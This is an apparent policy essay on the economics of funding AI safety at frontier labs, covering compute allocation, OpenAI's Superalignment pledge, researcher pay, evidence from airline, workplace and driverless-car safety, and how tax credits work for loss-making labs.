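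Now suppose customers would pay $12 million to use those chips. The testing then costs the lab $16 million, including $12 million in lost revenue and $4 million for staff. The lab would need a $10 million subsidy to break even, which is 100% of the cost in its accounts. A 20% subsidy pays $2 million in both cases, which is unnecessary when chips are idle and much too small when they are scarce.

Fixed commitments to pay for chips could in principle help safety teams by leaving them spare chips when customer demand slumps. But a lab also most needs cash during a slump, so its managers will probably cut prices to attract customers before they give idle chips to a research team, especially at a lab like OpenAI that still depends on investors. Anthropic could wait longer before cutting prices because of its reserves.

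Google and Meta own many of their chips, but they face the same choice. Google DeepMind can't use a chip that Google rents to Anthropic, and Google now has a price for that chip. xAI is in a similar position because its parent rents chips to a competitor.

### Who gets the chips

Labs don't give all their capacity to customers. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research, but the $9.7 billion is more likely to be the entire compute bill. If it covered research alone, compute would have cost $12.1 billion in total. Forlini puts the second quarter's total at $5.6 billion, which would leave about $6.5 billion for the first quarter, well over that quarter's revenue of $4.7 billion. Compute spending would also have fallen from the first quarter to the second while the business more than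 doubled.

On either reading, serving customers took only about a fifth to a quarter of the money Anthropic spent on compute. Most of the rest presumably went to research. A lab values its next model enough to use many of its chips for research rather than for today's customers, which fits Anthropic's heavy dependence on new models for revenue.

Anthropic estimated that safety work used only about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research led by AI systems used about 12%. The two categories might overlap, since an AI system can do safety research.

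Six percent of research compute would be about 4.5% to 5% of Anthropic's total compute. If that week was typical, the company was spending very roughly $1 billion a year on chips for safety. This estimate is crude because it combines one week in July with six months of accounts, and because Anthropic decided what to count as safety. If it is about right, a $50 million subsidy would pay for less than three weeks of the safety compute Anthropic already uses.

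Anthropic wrote in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its numbers to shift if labs coordinated to slow down. The allocation rule would predict the same shift.

The nearest figure for OpenAI is for a different measure, the compute used by safety monitoring. In August 2026, the company said that new monitoring added about 20% to its compute use (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). It had also paused some frontier training. The 20% presumably applies only to the work that OpenAI monitors, but the cost could still be large. If the example lab spent $10 billion of its research budget on compute and monitored all of it with the same 20% overhead, the monitoring would cost $2 billion, or five times its present safety budget.

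OpenAI accepted this cost without a subsidy while it was burning cash. It's hard to know how many chips a lab "can't spare" for safety, because the number depends a lot on whether managers see the work as optional.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

Three years earlier, in July 2023, OpenAI had made a much more famous promise to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a new team called Superalignment to lead the work. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, ran the team with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment.

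The promise was looser than it sounded. It covered only compute "secured to date", which fixed the amount in July 2023, so it would become a smaller share of OpenAI's compute as the company bought more. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute a year and promised 20, delivered as five a year for four years. If its capacity doubled every year, those five units would be 5% of the total in the first year and about 0.6% in the fourth. OpenAI also dedicated the compute to the problem, not to the team, and said it expected many teams to contribute, so it could count work done elsewhere in the company toward the promise.

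In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reports that the Superalignment team never got close to 20%, according to about half a dozen people familiar with its work. They said the team received compute through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which managers revised every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between budget meetings, but the company's leaders routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

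Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. One person said it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% to 2% for three years with most of it in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI couldn't have broken the promise before the middle of 2026.

The team did publish some research, including a study in December 2023 of how a weaker model could control a stronger one. But the shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas, according to one of Kahn's sources. Five sources said access got worse after Sutskever voted to fire Altman in November 2023, while another said the team had had the same trouble from the start. Sutskever never came back to work after Altman returned, so the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its share of chips.

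In May 2024, OpenAI announced that Sutskever was leaving, and Leike resigned days later. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In another post, which Fortune (2024) quoted, he described a long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities. OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people and moved its members to other groups.

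The common claim that the team received "1% to 2%" of OpenAI's compute has two sources. Kahn's 2024 article uses those numbers to describe one possible schedule for keeping the promise. A 2026 *New Yorker* investigation found that the team actually got only around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. The 2024 article supports the point that the team got far less than 20%, but it doesn't confirm the later number.

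If the *New Yorker*'s figure of 1% to 2% is right, the team received less compute than promised, even on a fairly generous reading of the promise. At 5% a year, it should have received about 4% of the July 2023 compute in the ten months it existed. The size of the shortfall is uncertain because it's unclear whether the 1% to 2% is a share of that compute or of OpenAI's larger total in 2024.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that they wanted to prioritize testing models in development over theoretical work about future ones. The refusals may therefore partly reflect a disagreement about which safety work was useful. They don't show how much compute OpenAI gave to safety as a whole.

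A cash grant probably wouldn't have helped the team much, because the team needed chips that OpenAI already had, and a few executives decided who got them. To change those decisions, a promise would have had to specify the total, the yearly amount, the kind of chip and who could use it.

### What researchers cost

Labs compete for a small number of people, and they pay accordingly. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee. The $2.6 billion gap between OpenAI's two loss figures for the third quarter of 2026 suggests that it is still paying on that scale. If the gap is all share-based pay, it comes to $10.4 billion a year, or $1.3 million each for a staff of 8,000. (The 8,000 is a guess.)

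These averages cover all kinds of staff, and safety researchers may earn more or less. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, a senior job managing severe risks from its models, at $555,000 plus shares. It hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic, so the hire moved a safety worker from one lab to the other without increasing their combined number.

Bidding for the most sought-after researchers rose sharply in 2025, when Meta was building a new "superintelligence" group. In June, Altman said Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that only a few people in senior roles could get offers like that. Still, the *New York Times* reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years. Amodei said Anthropic wouldn't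 match individual offers because that would be unfair to colleagues.

Meta was mostly bidding for people to build more capable models. But many safety researchers could do that work too, so a safety team has to compete with those offers or find people who care enough about safety to turn them down.

There are surprisingly few safety researchers. Stephen McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that about 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy and other non-technical work. These figures include people at universities and non-profits as well as at labs. They depend on how "safety" is defined, and the field has presumably grown since. If the 600 technical researchers each earned $1 million a year, their combined annual pay would cover less than a week of Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter of 2026.

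Money alone may not fix the shortage of people, because some researchers leave for other reasons. By August 2024, nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most kinds of work) had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had lost trust in the company's leaders. He refused to sign an exit agreement that banned criticism of OpenAI, even though he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it wouldn't take back anyone's vested shares.

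Anthropic had a similar departure in February 2026, when Mrinank Sharma, who led a team working on safeguards, resigned with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril". Sharma wrote of repeatedly seeing how hard it was to let values govern actions. The letter was vague about what had gone wrong, so it is weaker evidence about Anthropic than Leike's complaint was about OpenAI.

A departure doesn't always reduce total safety work. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to lead similar research. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, made the same move in August 2024, saying he wanted to focus on alignment. Which company employs researchers matters less to a government than whether they stay in the field and have the chips they need. A salary subsidy wouldn't have solved Leike's problem, and it might have paid OpenAI for a team it wasn't giving enough compute.

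### When a subsidy turns into higher pay

Even if a lab spends every subsidised dollar on safety researchers, the amount of research may grow much less than the budget. The economist Austan Goolsbee made this argument about government research funding in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998). Most research spending is on salaries, and the number of trained scientists changes slowly, so when the government pays for more research, employers bid for mostly the same people.

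Using survey data on wages, Goolsbee found that federal research spending significantly raised the pay of American scientists and engineers, especially in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Estimates that leave out this increase may overstate the effect of research policy by 30% to 50%. Companies that received no government money also had to pay their scientists more, which gave them a reason to do less research of their own.

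The size of this effect depends on the elasticity of supply, which is how much the number of researchers grows when pay rises. An elasticity of 0.5 means 10% higher pay brings in about 5% more researchers.

Suppose the example lab spends $100 million of its $400 million safety budget on 100 researchers, who cost $1 million each. The other $300 million goes on chips. A subsidy then leads the lab and all its competitors to raise their budgets for safety researchers by 20%. With an elasticity of 0.5, pay rises by about 13% and the number of researchers by only about 6%:

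106.3 researchers × $1.129 million = $120 million

The lab has spent another $20 million and gained about six researchers. Nearly $13 million of that went to raises for the 100 people it already had, so each extra researcher cost about $3.2 million. As a rule of thumb, the share of a budget increase that goes into higher pay is 1 divided by (1 + the elasticity), or about two-thirds in this case.

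If only the example lab gets the subsidy, however, it can hire close to 20 people from its competitors at near the going rate, and its accounts will show almost 20% more safety researchers. Most of these hires would have been doing safety work elsewhere anyway. A tax authority that audits one lab at a time would therefore conclude that the subsidy had added a lot of safety work when it had added very little.

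The figure of 0.5 is probably too pessimistic for AI safety. Goolsbee studied government spending on all kinds of research, and a country can't quickly produce more physicists. A subsidy for safety alone can draw people from outside the field, because many capability researchers could switch. Each one who does also leaves one fewer person working on capabilities. But a lab that loses a good capability researcher to its own safety team will probably try to hire a replacement, which pushes pay up again.

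Higher pay is still partly useful, because it may keep someone from taking an offer elsewhere and it gives students and engineers a reason to enter the field.

### More researchers, human or automated

The strongest reply to Goolsbee is that supply grows over time. McAleese's estimate of 600 technical safety researchers was about double the number for 2022. Much of that growth probably came from worry about AI and from new non-profit funding, so we can't infer the elasticity of supply from it. But it shows that the field can expand quickly for its size.

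If the elasticity rises to 2 over several years, the same 20% budget increase gives the example lab about 113 researchers, with pay only 6% higher. Each extra researcher then costs about $1.6 million, half as much as before. A permanent subsidy would therefore do more than a temporary one, which might end just as new researchers finished training. Paying for training would address the shortage more directly.

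But several years may be too long. An American doctorate usually takes at least five years, and OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). The company said it had already reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Automated research could ease the shortage of researchers much faster than universities can train new ones. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). An agent's workday isn't necessarily as valuable as a person's, and OpenAI cautioned that research has many other bottlenecks. People there still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI also argued that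 an automated AI researcher could work on safety and alignment.

Agents need chips, though, and so do the experiments they run. The example lab spends $300 million on chips for 100 safety researchers, or $3 million each. If agents let each person run twice as many experiments of the same size, the team needs another $300 million of chips, plus whatever the agents use. If managers don't provide those chips, the extra experiments wait in a queue. The team may still gain, because agents can help it choose better experiments and waste fewer chips, but its output won't double.

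The agents' work also needs checking. OpenAI's monitoring already uses a good deal of compute, and more agents mean more to monitor. Capability teams will want the same agents and chips. A salary subsidy could then target an input that no longer limits safety work, while a safety team with a full budget and hundreds of agents still has to request the compute to run them.

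## Safety in other companies that were short of cash or burning it

OpenAI's Superalignment team ran short of chips even though the company had plenty of investors' money. That is one case, and frontier labs are too few and too new to measure whether losses make a lab less careful. Airlines, factories and mines have decades of accident records, so economists can check whether companies in those industries become more dangerous when money is tight. Driverless-car developers are more like AI labs, because they raced each other to develop a dangerous product with investors' money, but there are only a few of them.

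### Airlines with thin profits

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the accident records of 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their operating margins (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue). Rose used each airline's margin from the year before, because an accident can reduce profit in the year it happens. Rose also controlled for flight length, experience, foreign routes and the harsh conditions in Alaska.

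Airlines with margins 7.6 percentage points higher had about 7.4% fewer accidents the next year. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The estimate falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, but the effect was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. So the explanation probably isn't that some airlines have managers who are good at both profits and safety.

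The effect seems to come mostly from the smaller airlines in the sample. Rose found no clear link between profits and accidents at the largest ones, perhaps because they could raise money more easily or because the federal regulator watched them more closely. But the average airline had only about 1.3 accidents a year, so the data can't rule out the same effect at airlines of every size.

Rose also studied incidents, which are hazards that stop short of an accident, at 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. At small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents. At large airlines, higher profits were associated with more reported incidents. That could mean profitable large airlines were more dangerous, or just that they reported more of their incidents.

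Later studies of airlines had mixed results. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) cites a 1997 study by Dionne and colleagues that linked debt to accidents only at airlines that owed more than they owned. It also cites a 2013 study by Phillips and Sertsios, which found that airlines in financial distress mishandled more baggage and arrived late more often.

Madsen, a researcher at Brigham Young University (BYU), studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. They were safest when their financial results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU. Each 10% gap between an airline's results and its profit goal was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident. One plausible reason is that trimming training or maintenance can make up a small shortfall but not a large one.

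In Rose's model, accidents rise steadily as profits fall, so Rose and Madsen disagree about airlines in deep financial trouble. If Madsen is right, a lab slightly behind its revenue target before a funding round may be more tempted to cut corners than a lab with enormous losses that everyone expected.

### Debt, cash and injuries at work

Cohn and Wardlaw matched employee injury logs from about 25,000 American workplaces between 2002 and 2009 to the accounts of the 2,251 listed companies that owned them. When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets (one standard deviation), injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the next year, and injuries serious enough to keep someone off work were 6.5% higher.

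Companies with more cash also had fewer injuries, but this pattern disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. They therefore looked for events that gave some companies more or less cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004, the US government let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, a windfall for companies with profits abroad.
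- When credit markets froze in 2007 and 2008, companies with a lot of debt about to fall due suddenly had less cash to spend.
- Oil prices rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to over $130 in 2008, which gave oil companies more money for their workplaces outside the oil business.

Injuries rose at companies that ran short of cash and fell at those that received more. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in yearly cash flow reduces injuries by 8% to 12%.

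But that increase is very large, at nearly 15% of the company's assets. The tax holiday was worth only about 4% of assets to the companies it helped, and their injuries fell by about 2.4%. For a company with $50 billion in assets, roughly what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, 4% would be $2 billion. Giving cash without conditions can improve safety at a company that is short of cash, but it is an expensive way to prevent accidents.

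Each of the three tests has weaknesses. The companies that the credit freeze hit hardest already had a different trend in injuries, and the oil test covers only 19 companies. Still, unrelated flaws are unlikely to push all three results in the same direction.

Safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each injury costs the employer about $99,000, so companies that cut safety spending may be hurting themselves as well as their workers. They mention the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people. Federal investigators blamed it partly on a decision not to replace a worn valve, which was made to cut costs. BP was making large profits at the time, so managers can face the same pressure to cut costs at a company that isn't short of cash.

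Lenders can add to this pressure. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) examines companies that broke the terms of their loans, which gives lenders more say in how a company operates. Ordinary employees were less safe afterwards, which the paper attributes to pressure to cut costs.

### Injuries after private equity buyouts

*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found that injuries fell after private equity buyouts of listed American companies. A private equity firm typically buys a company with a lot of borrowed money and plans to sell it at a profit a few years later, so buyouts should be especially bad for safety if debt and demanding investors make companies less safe.

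A study of buyouts from 1997 to 2007 compared each bought-out workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry. Yearly injuries per hundred employees fell by 0.74 to 1.00 relative to the other workplaces, or 11% to 15% of the earlier rate, from the four years before a buyout to the four years after. The fall began in the second year, which fits the idea that new owners need time to change how a company works.

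At least part of the improvement after buyouts was probably real, because government inspectors also found fewer violations on surprise visits. But companies report their own injuries, so new owners might also have discouraged reporting.

Injuries fell less after buyouts that used more debt, so debt still seems to have done some harm, but other changes more than made up for it on average. Executives told Cohn and colleagues that the new owners collected more information and monitored operations more closely. Injuries fell more at companies that many stock analysts had followed and whose shareholders had traded often. Cohn and colleagues suggest that leaving the stock market may have freed managers from pressure over short-term results, though they call this speculative. An earlier draft of the same study, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2018), found no fall at companies that were already private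 before the buyout.

Private equity firms may have chosen to buy companies that were easy to improve. Those companies were also mostly established businesses, not start-ups burning cash. The study is good evidence that investor ownership doesn't always reduce safety, but we can't infer much from it about venture investors funding a race. If the short-term pressure explanation is right, it's mildly bad news for Anthropic, which has just gone public, although its founders' votes give its managers more protection from that pressure than most public companies' managers have.

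### Uber's test cars

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Uber was using investors' money to cover losses of billions of dollars a year. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, later described in detail how Uber's self-driving unit had managed its risks.

The unit had over 1,000 employees but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations handled safety as an extra duty and had no experience in safety management.

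The car's sensors picked up Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and lost track of her earlier movements each time the label changed. Uber hadn't designed it to expect people to cross the road away from a crosswalk. When the software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second because Uber was worried about false alarms.

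Volvo built the car with automatic emergency braking. Uber turned this off in self-driving mode, partly because Volvo's and Uber's radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

That left the human operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone. Until autumn 2017, Uber had put two people in each car. It then switched to one, which it said let it run more cars. A company with 80 trained operators on a shift, for example, can run 40 cars with two people in each or 80 with one. Uber moved scarce staff from checking to testing, much as a lab might move chips from safety research to training a new model. The cars had cameras pointing at the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video.

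The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's distraction and that Uber's "inadequate safety culture" had contributed. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that Uber "did not make safety the top priority", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the next day and didn't resume until 20 December. By then it had gone back to two people per car and installed cameras that sounded an alert when the driver looked away. It had changed the frequency of its radars so that Volvo's braking could stay on, removed the one-second delay and set up a separate safety department. In Uber's own simulation, its September 2018 software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

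Uber was still making operating losses when it did all this, so a lack of money can't explain why it didn't do so earlier. The delay probably hurt Uber more than the expense. Uber lost nine months of road testing, and when the NTSB finished its report in late 2019, the company was still limiting itself to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at 25 mph.

### Cruise and Waymo

Cruise, which was 80% owned by General Motors (GM), even more clearly lost money by choice. It had operating losses of more than $10 billion from 2016 onwards and revenue of less than $500 million, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*.

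In 2022 Cruise became the first company to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, then concentrated on growth, Mathews (2024) reports in *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup to*. Cruise reportedly had an internal target of $150 million in yearly revenue by the end of 2023 and a public target of $1 billion by 2025. One former employee described a constant sense that GM was watching and that Waymo, Cruise's main rival, was ahead.

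Some former Cruise employees thought the company had released its cars too early, but another said it had tested them thoroughly and had reduced or stopped the fleet over small problems in 2022. So it's hard to say how much the push for growth reduced safety before the accident.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car ran her over, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. At meetings with officials the next day, Cruise staff played or tried to play a video of the crash, but they didn't mention the dragging, and connection problems kept some officials from seeing the video. According to Cruise, the law firm it hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to government, among other things.

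California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, the same day that GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, told analysts about plans to expand. Cruise soon took its cars off the road nationwide. Vogt resigned, about 900 people lost their jobs, and GM cut the yearly budget by $1 billion. GM also gave a new chief safety officer the power to veto each step of the relaunch. The safety chief therefore gained authority while the company was losing money and staff, which is the opposite of what one would expect if less cash simply meant less safety.

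In December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis because of the time and money they would need. It expected to save over $1 billion a year, according to S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise’s robo-taxi development*.

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, also ran large losses for years. Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's results separately, but the group of ventures that includes it lost about $4 billion in 2023. Waymo moved more slowly than Cruise. According to Mathews, it drove 20 million miles with people behind the wheel before it sent out cars without them. When GM gave up on robotaxis, Waymo was expanding into more cities (Transport Topics, *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*). Waymo didn't lose the market by being cautious, though it might have if Cruise hadn't had its accident.

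### What made the difference

All three developers were losing money, so the losses can't explain why they behaved differently. Part of the reason may be how long their funders were willing to cover those losses. Alphabet could support Waymo for years from its advertising profits, while GM, a carmaker with much thinner margins, wanted revenue from Cruise soon. But three companies are too few to separate this from differences in technology or management, and a rich parent company can also decide to stop funding losses.

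The authorities' power to stop the cars mattered more than fines did, because losing the permit stopped Cruise's business. Mathews reports that Cruise paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million, and AP's *GM to retreat from robotaxis and stop funding its Cruise autonomous vehicle* (2024) links to a report of a $500,000 fine for lying about the crash. Even with the $112,500 that Cruise offered to California's utilities regulator, the total is at most about $12.6 million, or little more than 1% of the amount GM cut from one year's budget.

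Arizona had much less control over Uber before the crash. It didn't require companies to apply before testing. Its governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, when Uber had already stopped them. The NTSB listed the state's weak oversight among the factors behind the crash.

The harm was also unusually easy to see, because a car hit an identifiable person on a public street while its cameras were recording. But Cruise's staff did not realise until the next morning that the car had dragged her, and regulators depended on Cruise for the full video. If someone uses an AI model to plan an attack, there may be no equivalent of a crash scene, and the best evidence may be in the lab's own logs.

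### Short of cash, or losing money by choice

A company is short of cash when it can't pay for projects that it knows are worth more than they cost. A company loses money by choice when it spends more than it earns in order to grow, and investors are willing to cover the difference. Most of the statistical evidence is about companies that were short of cash, such as struggling airlines and manufacturers with heavy debts. The driverless-car developers were losing money by choice, and frontier labs mostly are too.

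When the price of a metal rises, a mine has more cash for safety, but the output it loses for each hour spent on safety is also worth more. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, studied price changes at American metal mines and found that higher prices substantially increased injuries and violations of safety rules. Changes that gave mines more cash without making their output more valuable reduced injuries. The higher value of lost output usually had a larger effect than the extra cash.

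Under the allocation rule, a boom raises the return that safety work has to match, just as a cash shortage does. But an unconditional grant doesn't lower that return in a boom, because another hour of digging (or another chip) is still worth just as much in production.

Anthropic in late 2026 looks much more like a mine in a boom than a struggling airline. But its compute contracts work a lot like debt, so if revenue collapsed, it could eventually end up like the indebted companies that Cohn and Wardlaw studied.

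OpenAI chose to run at a loss, but it is already closer to that position because it still needs new funding. If investors refused to pay for its plans, its safety teams would face the kind of cuts described in the injury studies. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams depend on their parent companies' willingness to keep funding them, as Waymo and Cruise did, and xAI partly does too.

The direction of these effects is more likely to carry over to AI than their size. A factory that cuts its safety budget injures its own workers, who can quit or demand higher pay, and it has to record the injuries. The worst harms from AI would fall mostly on people outside the lab and might have no precedent. A lab could therefore cut its work to prevent these harms, whether or not it was short of cash, and show no change in its accident record for years.

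## How a tax credit works for a company that owes no tax

A government that wanted to make safety work cheaper for AI labs might well start with a tax credit, because the United States has used one to encourage research since 1981. But a credit reduces the tax a company owes, and a lab that loses money may owe none for years. The lab can usually keep the credit and use it later. The credit's value to the lab depends on how long it has to wait and how badly it needs the money now.

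### What the tax rules do with a dollar of research

A company first subtracts its research costs from its taxable income and then claims a credit against whatever tax is left.

For decades, companies could deduct research costs in the year they spent the money. In 2022, they had to start spreading domestic research costs over five years and foreign research costs over 15, according to Tax Notes' *Demystifying Sections 174 and 174A After OBBBA* (2025). Congress permanently restored the immediate deduction in July 2025, but only for domestic research, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *New Section 174A Restores Domestic R&E Deductibility* (2025).

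Deducting a dollar saves a profitable company 21 cents at the federal rate of 21%, while a company without profits just reports a bigger loss. The deduction is the same for safety research and capability research, so it doesn't favor either.

The Internal Revenue Code's *Credit for increasing research activities* lets a company claim 20% of its qualifying research spending above a base amount, or 14% of whatever exceeds half its average for the previous three years. If the example lab spends $10 billion on qualifying research every year, the 14% method gives it a credit of $700 million a year. The lab must then either reduce its deduction by the amount of the credit or accept a smaller credit, which lowers the credit's value by about a fifth.

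A company that owes no tax carries its losses and unused credits forward to later years. Under current law, losses never expire, but they can offset at most 80% of taxable income in any later year. Credits expire after 20 years and can cover only about 75% of a year's tax, and the company has to use the oldest ones first.

Suppose the example lab finally has $10 billion of taxable income. Its old losses cancel $8 billion, and it owes $420 million on the other $2 billion. Credits can cover $315 million of that, so it pays $105 million. But the lab also has $4.2 billion of ordinary research credits from six years at $700 million a year, and any new safety credit would fall under the same $315 million limit. The worked examples assume the lab uses its safety credit after six years, which may be optimistic.

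A change of owners can further delay a company's use of its old losses and credits. If large shareholders increase their combined stake by more than 50 percentage points within three years, the company can use its old losses only up to a yearly limit. The limit is roughly the company's value at the time multiplied by an interest rate that the government publishes, so it matters much more to a lab in trouble than to one that investors are keen on. At a rate of 3.5%, a lab worth $100 billion could still use $3.5 billion of old losses a year, but a lab that sold itself for $5 billion after a collapse could use only $175 million. A similar limit applies to old credits.

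Very young companies are an exception, because they can use some of their research credit against the payroll taxes they owe as employers. The maximum is $500,000 a year, according to the IRS's *Qualified small business payroll tax credit for increasing research activities*. *Revisiting the Research Credit for Startups* (Andress, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company must have revenue below $5 million and no revenue from more than five years ago to qualify. No frontier lab comes close to qualifying, and $500,000 would pay for about 11 hours of the example lab's safety work.

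### Why the reported loss is a poor guide

A company's loss in its accounts can be very different from its loss for tax purposes. Between 2022 and 2024, some companies that were losing money had taxable profits. Suppose a start-up had $1 billion of revenue in 2023 and spent $2 billion on domestic research. It lost $1 billion, but it could deduct only a tenth of the research cost, or $200 million, in the first year. It therefore had $800 million of taxable income and owed $168 million in tax.

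Share-based pay often makes a company's taxable income lower than the profit it reports, so a company can report a healthy profit and owe no income tax. Its accounts generally record a stock award at its value on the day the company promises it, but the tax deduction generally depends on its value when the employee receives it. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to about $1.5 trillion in November. If it promised an employee $1 million of stock in February and handed it over in November, it would record a cost of $1 million but deduct nearly $4 million, or somewhat less after dilution.

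The $72.4 billion charge on Anthropic's convertible notes probably didn't reduce its tax, because a company generally can't deduct a rise in the value of shares it has promised to issue. So the largest part of Anthropic's reported loss doesn't affect when it could use a credit. The amount of investors' money it has used is a better guide. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had used only about $10 billion since it was founded. Losses of that size wouldn't offset many years of profit at a company as large as Anthropic.

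Deductions for employees' stock could be much larger, though. Anthropic might start paying substantial tax within a year or two, or much later, depending partly on its share price. A rising share price would make the company richer but also increase these deductions, which would delay its use of tax credits.

Google and Meta, as parent companies of AI labs, make large profits, so they should usually be able to use a small safety credit quickly. But they also own many of their chips, and companies can now deduct the full cost of such equipment when they start using it, even though their accounts spread the cost over several years. Even a profitable parent could therefore run short of taxable income temporarily if it buys enormous numbers of chips.

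### What a delayed credit is worth

If a lab earns a credit of c for each dollar it spends, waits T years to use it and discounts future money at a rate r, the effective subsidy rate is:

c / (1 + r)^T

For the example lab, which discounts at 15% a year, a 25% credit used after six years is worth 0.25 / 1.15⁶, or about 10.8 cents per dollar spent. After ten years, it is worth 6.2 cents. If investors become nervous and the lab starts discounting at 30%, a credit six years away is worth 5.2 cents.

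The same law would therefore give different labs very different incentives. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams could receive close to the full 25 cents through their parent companies. Anthropic has plenty of cash, so it can discount the credit at a lower rate, and it may not have to wait long to use it. With a 10% discount rate and a two-year wait, the credit would be worth 20.7 cents. OpenAI would probably get the least, since it expects to keep burning cash and can't be sure of its next funding round. xAI's position depends on how much tax SpaceX owes.

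Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and the American research credit excludes research done abroad. A safety credit with the same exclusion would miss much of the lab's work unless Google moved it to the United States.

The formula also assumes that the lab eventually uses the credit, and many companies don't. In *Estimating the Present Value of R&D Tax Benefits in the United States*, Pecoraro, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) at Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation followed the confidential tax returns of companies that did research between 2012 and 2016. Companies used about 56% of their research credits in the first year. Those that had to carry forward both deductions and credits used only about 10% of the carried-forward credits within five years, and the researchers project that about 80% will expire.

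One reason is that a company uses its older losses and credits before its new ones. In one example, two companies each spend $25 on research in a year when they lose money, which earns them the same tax benefit on paper. Each has $50 of income the next year. The first company enters that year with $10 of older losses and $2 of older credits, and uses all of the benefit from the new research. The second has $60 of older losses, which cancel all its income, so it uses none of the new benefit that year.

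These results don't apply directly to frontier labs. The tax rate was 35% then, losses from earlier years could offset all of a year's taxable income rather than 80% as they can now, and half the companies in the sample had less than $20 million in assets. A frontier lab is more likely than most of those companies to become very profitable, but it could also fail. If there is only a 70% chance that the example lab ever uses its credit, the credit's expected value falls from 10.8 cents to 7.6 cents. That adjustment counts the risk twice if the 15% discount rate already includes it.

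### Paying the credit in cash

A refundable credit solves most of this problem because the government pays the company in cash when the credit exceeds its tax. The example lab would get 25 cents for each dollar of safety work, which would be worth about 22 cents if the payment came a year later. With a transferable credit, the lab sells its credit to a company that owes tax. If the buyer pays 92 cents for each dollar of credit, the lab gets 23 cents for each dollar of safety work and the buyer saves 2 cents.

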